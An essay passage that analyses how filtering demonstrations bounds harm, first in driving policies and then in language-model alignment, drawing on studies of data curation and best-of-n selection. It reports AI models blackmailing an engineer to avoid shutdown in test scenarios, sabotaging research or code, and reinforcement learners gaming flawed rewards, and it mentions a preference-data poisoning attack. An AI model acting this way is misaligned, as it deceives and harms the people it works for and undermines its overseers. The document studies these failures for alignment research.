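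When engineers filter clips for each decision separately, the limits on how much each filter can raise a mistake's frequency can multiply. Suppose a certain crash requires a driver to follow too closely and then brake late, and each mistake occurs independently in 5% of the relevant clips, so drivers make both 0.25% of the time. If engineers keep 10% of each kind of clip, including all the bad ones, the clone makes each mistake half the time and both 25% of the time. The combination becomes a hundred times more frequent, although each filter can raise the frequency of a single mistake at most tenfold. A filter that kept 10% of whole trips could have raised the combination to at most 2.5% of the kept trips. MIRI's summary mentions a related weakness, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For a harm that requires only one bad decision, the risks from separate clips roughly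 add, so the limit for the whole trip stays near tenfold.

**Unrecorded situations.** All of this assumes that the clone copies its data exactly. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), a theoretical paper on combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning, analyses a form of cloning that adds one imaginary recording of each possible action in every situation. If there are three possible actions and no driver enters the oncoming lane in 1,000 recordings of a situation, the clone enters it once in 1,003 times. If a filter keeps only 30 of those recordings, the clone enters it once in 33 times. Where there are no recordings, the clone chooses among the three actions at random.

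A neural network's guesses are more sensible than that because they draw on similar situations. But they are still guesses once the car drifts away from the recorded situations, and the limit doesn't cover them. The same paper proves an upper bound on the KL divergence between the clone and its demonstrators over whole trips, and this bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of recordings. Discarding 97% of the data makes the bound about 33 times as large. A very small $q$ raises the allowance for harm and also gives the network less to learn from.

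Carmakers can use simple rules to block the worst of these errors. Lang said that Li Auto uses a few "brute-force rules" to block extreme commands, such as turning the steering wheel by 180 degrees. Such rules block actions that no driver would take, but not ordinary actions at the wrong moment.

When each version of the software trains on filtered recordings of the version before it, the keep fractions multiply, and the combined limit is 1 divided by their product. After 20 rounds, the limit is 2.8 if the filter keeps 95% each time and 87 if it keeps 80%. Two rounds at 3% give a limit of 1,111. In the image experiments by Ferbach and colleagues, which kept 1 picture in 20 each round, the limit passes three million after five rounds.

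### Filters compared with weights

Weighting demonstrations also has a limit. In any one situation, it can multiply an action's human rate by at most the largest weight divided by the average weight. For a filter, the largest weight is 1 and the average is $q$, so the limit is again $1/q$.

Suppose again that only 1 driver in 200 stops fully at the stop sign, so that engineers need to give full stops a weight of 3,781 to get them 95% of the time. The average weight is then 19.9, so the weighting can make a behavior at most 190 times as common as it is among human drivers. Anything that tends to come with full stops can increase by the same factor. If another car hits 1 in 10,000 fully stopped cars from behind, this happens on 1 approach in 2 million among human drivers and on about 1 in 10,500 with the clone. The increase comes from making the car obey the law, and engineers can't avoid it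 by choosing a filter or weights, because raising full stops from 0.5% to 95% requires a limit of at least 190.

Filters and weights do differ in how much data they leave. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues compared the two in simulated walking and hopping tasks. Their policies took a target score as an input, and an extra training term kept them close to the data when the target was very high. One version trained on only the top 10% of recordings by score. The other gave every recording a weight that fell gradually as its score got further from the best. The weights did better on all three walking datasets and one of the three hopping datasets, and the filter did better on the other two.

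The gap was largest on a walking dataset with many poor recordings, where an expert would score about 100. The weighted policy scored 72.8 and the filtered one 53.9, about the same as the basic method with neither change (54.0). Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to variance, since a policy trained on few recordings depends heavily on which ones they are. On a similar hopping dataset, though, the filtered policy scored higher, 92.1 to 87.7.

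How much filtering hurts a driving policy seems to depend on how much data the filter removes. Liu and colleagues cut 40% of their recordings with no loss in score, but cloning got worse when Lu and colleagues kept only the hardest 1%. Neither study directly compares a filter with weights, and the score Liu and colleagues used may have missed rare harms.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately bad reward:

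- In Mountain Car, where a car between two hills has to reach a finish line, the reward was how far right the car was. The reinforcement learner stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot that should move forward, the reward was how far it leaned. The learner leaned and fell over.
- In Video Pinball the reward was the game's score, but the intended goal included a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The learner trapped the ball.

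In all three tasks the quantilizers did better than the maximiser on the intended goal. Keeping the top 1% helped substantially in Hopper compared with a plain clone of all the demonstrations, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the clone in the other two tasks. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines overstates these results.

The pinball result is awkward for the theory, because the guarantee held only in that task. The small amount of data may be one reason. A 1% filter leaves about four of the 380 recorded pinball games, whereas in Hopper it leaves 38 of 3,835. The Hopper policy also moved each joint by the average of its predicted movements, which can be a movement that no demonstrator made, like the 0.65-metre pass of the cyclist. The limit applies only to a policy that samples from what people did.

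### A written reward with the same limit

Taylor's quantilizer ranks actions with a written utility function. Its guarantee depends only on the human distribution and on $q$, so it holds however bad that function is. The protection in curated imitation therefore comes from the drivers, and the absence of a written reward adds nothing to it.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from human driving can offer the same protection. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* studies a method that first clones the demonstrations, then maximises a reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the clone. In a single situation, the best policy multiplies each action's human probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the action's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one, as in the identity between weights and rewards. If the rewards of the best and worst actions differ by at most $R$, no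 action can become more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as common as it is among drivers. Matching the limit of 33 for Li Auto's filter would mean setting $\beta$ so that $R/\beta$ is 3.5. An action that no driver ever takes keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

A cap on the KL divergence alone limits a policy less than a keep fraction does. The trips that survive a filter keeping 3% are exactly $\log(1/0.03) = 3.5$ nats from the full set of trips. If an engineer instead allowed any policy within 3.5 nats of the drivers, an action that drivers take once in 10 billion trips could reach 17% of trips, because the divergence is an average and a rare action adds little to it. The filter would hold the same action to at most 1 trip in 300 million. A reward would have to favour the action enormously to push it to 17%, so the engineer also needs to limit the reward for any single outcome.

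Some methods that mix rewards with imitation don't have the limit at all. Lu and colleagues added a reward to the ordinary cloning objective, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to what drivers did but doesn't directly penalise it for doing things they never did. Consider a single decision where every recorded driver waits, and some manoeuvre that nobody tried earns 10 points more because of a mistake in the reward. With a weight of 1 on the cloning term, the policy that waits with probability $p$ scores

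$$10\,(1-p) + \log p,$$

which is highest at $p = 0.1$. The policy takes the untried manoeuvre nine times out of ten. A penalty of $\beta$ per nat for departing from the drivers would have ruled it out completely. Carey makes a broader complaint about methods that choose one action by a weighted sum of reward and imitation, which is that their losses can be arbitrarily large if the reward is wrong.

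A carmaker could therefore publish a written reward for outsiders to criticise and still keep its cars within a known distance of human driving. It would have to publish the penalty too, along with how often its drivers do the things people worry about. Without those rates, no one can use a limit of 33 to work out how often the car may do harm.

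## Selected demonstrations as a way to align language models

A carmaker can keep its cars within a known distance of human driving because it starts from recordings of people driving. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, similarly start from text people wrote and select from it. If choosing demonstrations is a good way to give a car its values, it might work for AI systems in general.

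### From web text to chosen answers

*Pretraining*, which uses most of the data, is behavioural cloning on text. A program cuts the text into *tokens*, words or pieces of words. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the loss is the same formula as for driving. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete pipeline for a fairly small model with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. The model learns from 500 billion tokens of web text, and then from 50 billion tokens of longer and better text in a stage called *midtraining*.

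The resulting model continues any document as its writers might, and *post-training* turns it into an assistant. Tice and colleagues first train their model to imitate the answers in 2.15 million example conversations, 150,000 of them about safety. They then train it on 270,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, which raises the probability of the better one.

Developers curate at each of these stages. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Beam removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data before pretraining. They later trained one copy of the model for ability and another on data about the principles it should follow, then merged what the two had learned. Developers can also give a kind of text more weight by adding more of it, often written by another model.

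Labeling the training data works too. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and scattered a warning marker through the harmful passages, so that the model learned to predict the marker. When the model generates text, a search procedure discards the half of the candidate continuations after which the model is most likely to predict the marker. The method resembles the "good" mark for driving recordings, except that the marker here labels what to avoid.

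Annotation guidelines also have a counterpart in language model training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its language model, Claude, to have, and they state that the document plays a crucial role in training.

### Keeping the best of n answers

Developers can also let the model produce its own demonstrations. They sample $n$ answers to each question, keep the one a judge scores highest, and train the model on the kept answers. This is the same operation as filtering driving trips.

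Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $x$, and $u(x)$ the share of its answers that score lower than $x$. If there are no ties, $x$ wins when the other $n-1$ answers all score lower, which has probability $u(x)^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ samples could be $x$, so the kept answers follow

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = p(x)\; n\, u(x)^{n-1}.$$

Training on the best of $n$ sampled answers is the weighted clone with $w = n\,u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the fraction of the model's answers that a given answer beats. As a filter, it keeps each answer with probability $u^{n-1}$. This averages $1/n$ over all the model's answers, so no answer can become more than $n$ times as common. With $n = 4$, the best answer gets a weight of 4, the median answer 1/2, and an answer that beats only a quarter of the others 1/16.

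Best-of-four keeps one sample in four, the same fraction as a carmaker that clones the best quarter of its trips, but it changes the model less. The carmaker's cutoff gives every kept trip a weight of four and every other trip a weight of zero, which moves the model 1.39 nats from where it started, compared with 0.64 for best-of-four.

The implicit reward, $\log n + (n-1)\log u$, depends only on an answer's rank. Two judges who put the answers in the same order therefore have the same effect, even if one finds rude answers slightly worse than polite ones and the other finds them intolerable.

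If the judge only passes or fails answers, and one answer in five fails, then all four samples fail 0.16% of the time. In theory, then, selecting from just four samples nearly removes a fault, and further rounds strengthen the effect, as Ferbach and colleagues proved for images.

### What selection alone achieves

Anthropic tried a similar method, with a much smaller effect. It had found in tests that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, in which an AI has a goal and an unethical way to reach it. They used a language model to select only the responses that did not take the unethical option. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these responses and tested it on three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging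 research and framing someone for a crime. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%.

An ideal learner would never have chosen the unethical option in the training scenarios, because every kept demonstration was a refusal. The test scenarios were slightly different, so the result depended on what the network had learned from the refusals. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that it had not learned much, since many responses ignored the unethical option without reasoning about it.

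Tice and colleagues filtered the pretraining text instead. They removed nearly all discussion of AI, 9.3% of the data, and replaced it with more of the remaining text. Then they asked the model 4,174 questions, each describing a dilemma for an AI and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. On the main set of questions, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered text. Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a weak preference for the aligned action.

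Filtering can also make a model less safe. Maini and colleagues measured how often small models complied with harmful requests after further training on mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. A model pretrained on raw web text complied 38.8% of the time, compared with 43.8% for one pretrained only on the safest text. They think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

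A stricter filter may prevent unsafe behaviour but remove too much other data. In *MedSafetyWorld*, the test setting of *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), removing all data related to unsafe outcomes brought successful attacks close to zero but also cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. A milder filter, which removed only explicitly unsafe data, left the model able to infer unsafe behaviour from the safe data.

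The same limit appears in post-training data. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), deleting the 10% of examples that a judge model rated worst lowered the success rate of one attack from 38% to 35%, a small change given the margins of error. Deleting more did not help further, probably because the judge began removing harmless data that supported safety. A filter that scored examples by their effect on the network lowered the attack's success rate to 30% after deleting 20% of the data, but the rate was back to 39% after it deleted 40%.

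Some "bad" data is even useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, an unmoderated and often abusive forum, to clean pretraining text. A model trained with 10% of its data from 4chan scored 49.5 on a 100-point toxicity test, against 41.4 for a model trained only on clean text. After a mild adjustment that pushed each model's internal activity away from toxicity, the scores fell to 16.3 and 36.3. The model trained on 4chan posts apparently represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to suppress. Adding more than 10% reduced the benefit. The models had about a billion parameters, so the best share for a large model is unknown.

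Filtering training data works better for removing knowledge than for shaping conduct. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological weapons took less than 1% of the training computation, and that the resulting gap in the model's knowledge remained after 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining. The model could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt.

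### Text written to stated principles

The improvements were larger when developers added text that models had written for the purpose. Each row of the table measures something different, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Experiment and measure | Before | Selection alone | With text written for the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues: misaligned choices | 45% | 31% | 9% |
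| Maini and colleagues: compliance with harmful requests | 38.8% | 43.8% | 20.0% |
| Kutasov and colleagues: misbehaviour in three scenarios | 22% | 15% | about 1% |

Tice and colleagues had language models write research papers, news articles and stories in which an AI faces a dilemma and acts well. These made up about 1% of the training data. Many of these documents covered the same dilemmas as the test, but the rate of misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents. After post-training, the gap between this model and the unfiltered one was still 25 points when both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 points, and scores on one test of everyday physical reasoning fell by 11. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

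Maini and colleagues added their text in steps. Rewriting mildly harmful pages as explanations of the harm lowered compliance to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests based on the worst pages lowered it to 25.1%, and adding essays on why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. The warning marker and the search procedure lowered it to 8.4%.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the reasons in a demonstration mattered more than the action. They gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to defer to established rules, and its responses then discussed the ethics of the situation. They deleted the instructions before training on these responses, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%. With about three times as much data, it fell to 1%.

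Another dataset did as well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. Its examples show a user who has the ethical problem and Claude giving advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, only slightly lower than before training.

The limit of $1/q$ covers only demonstrations from the original distribution, and a rewritten answer may be one that no person would have given. The guarantee therefore does not cover rewriting, which accounted for most of the effect in Anthropic's data. Premise (3) of the critics' argument is also easy to confirm here, since identifiable people wrote the values down in prose and a model turned them into demonstrations.

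A model can also do well on a test and still misbehave elsewhere. Training Claude on scenarios resembling the test lowered its rate of misbehaviour on the test but not on broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models trained on principles. Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own models, so outside replication would be valuable.

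### The case for imitation as a general strategy

Elluswamy made the most direct case for imitation, arguing that a robot trained on human data picks up values that nobody has to state. Text looks like an even better source of values than driving because people write down their reasons as well as their actions, as in an advice column, while a recording of a driver waiting behind a cyclist shows only the action. The finding that demonstrations work better when they include reasons supports this.

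The second part of the case is the limit on harm behind Taylor's quantilizers, which holds even when the score used for selection is wrong. This protection would matter a lot in a general-purpose assistant, which faces far more situations than its designers can anticipate.

Pretraining text includes examples of people behaving badly, such as fraud, abuse and bad advice. It also contains many stories about AIs, and a model that plays an AI assistant may copy these instead of copying people. Kutasov and colleagues think this explains the blackmail, because Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, and when it acted as an agent with software tools, it fell back on how AI characters behave in fiction. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. No person has ever been a program facing deletion, so the only available demonstrations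 of how to act in that situation were guesses by fiction writers.

Tice and colleagues reply that developers can add better stories, and Li and colleagues argue that a model may need bad examples to recognise them. Both replies rely on later curation to teach the model which examples to follow, so both groups concede that raw human text is not enough.

**Selecting demonstrations brings the designers' values back in.** Mobileye made this objection to Tesla, and it applies at least as strongly to text. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could use their technique equally well, and they leave open which values a model should have. Anthropic's constitution has the advantage of being public, so people can dispute it, unlike Tesla's annotation policies. But they can learn from it only what the company asked for.

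*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) measured how far a model's conduct can depart from written rules it was trained on. The models' task was to choose ships for trade routes. In midtraining, a model trained on 190 million tokens about a charter of seven rules for dispatchers. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the most profitable ship was also the one the charter required. When profit and the charter later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit over the charter cut that rate to 13%, though the model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

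Recordings of full stops are ambiguous in the same way, because many drivers stop only for cross traffic. For a language model, a single careless supplier could provide 2% of the data.

**Some tasks have no human demonstrations.** Baines and colleagues start from the point that developers cannot demonstrate every behaviour they want, a problem that is more serious for work people cannot do or check. Selection can exceed ordinary human performance only by finding rare successes. Suppose people would produce a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts. To get it half the time, a developer has to raise its rate 5,000-fold, and a harmful answer that people give equally rarely could, in the worst case, become more common by the same factor. This limit on harmful answers loosens as the system gets further beyond typical human ability. If no one ever produces the proof, selection cannot find it, and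 the developer needs reinforcement learning with a reward that somebody specifies.

The main reply is that a model can learn principles from demonstrations and apply them in situations the demonstrations don't cover. The advice dataset is the best evidence for this, since advising a user is quite different from resisting the temptation to blackmail someone. Anthropic also found that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

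The evidence from the shipping experiments is weaker. Baines and colleagues showed their largest model examples of five of the seven rules and tested it on the other two, which it had only read about in midtraining. The model followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. In a smaller model the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the midtraining documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them. When one form of reinforcement learning replaced cloning, the charter's effect nearly disappeared.

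Neither side has settled the question. Anthropic tested large working models, but it used its own tests. The shipping results come from a fictional task, and Baines and colleagues say their methods may differ from those of the leading companies. Both sets of results concern tasks that people can do and check. Kutasov and colleagues call the alignment of superintelligent models an unsolved problem.

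### Where text differs from driving

A carmaker can take its standard for stops from traffic law, which requires full stops regardless of how people drive. The law forbids some kinds of text, such as threats, but it does not specify how a chatbot should answer someone who asks whether to leave a marriage or report a colleague. Reasonable people disagree about these answers, so a filter for "good" advice depends much more on who defines "good" than a filter for good stops does.

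Counting how often a behavior occurs is also harder for language models than for driving. A driving policy outputs a few numbers, and a tester can read the car's speed at the line. A language model picks from tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so long answers almost never repeat. The $1/q$ limit requires knowing how often people give harmful advice, so somebody first has to sort answers into harmful and harmless. Consequences are little help in this sorting, because a collision shows up within seconds, while bad advice may do its damage years later, where the developer can't see it.

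Language models now do much of this sorting, and they also write much of the training text. Tice and colleagues used six models to write about 15 million documents, another to write the test questions and yet another to validate them. Maini and colleagues trained their filter on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 and generated 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. Recordings of human drivers keep a driving policy close to human behaviour even if the filter is poor, but when one model writes the demonstrations and another approves them, human behaviour influences both models only indirectly.

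The judge may also share the faults it is supposed to catch. When Kutasov and colleagues filtered responses with the model Anthropic normally used to score answers, they got worse results than with a purpose-built judge. They believe the scoring model, like Claude, was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in those scenarios. Outsiders can also distort the selection. Wei and Zhang designed an attack for competing platforms, such as ChatGPT and Claude, in which one company learns the preferences of a rival's users and then reverses a limited number of them, choosing the reversals that do the most damage.

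A language model's behavior is easier to check when the model acts through software, because a blackmail email it sends is about as easy to count as a missed stop sign. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure that such tests have found in leading models working as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.
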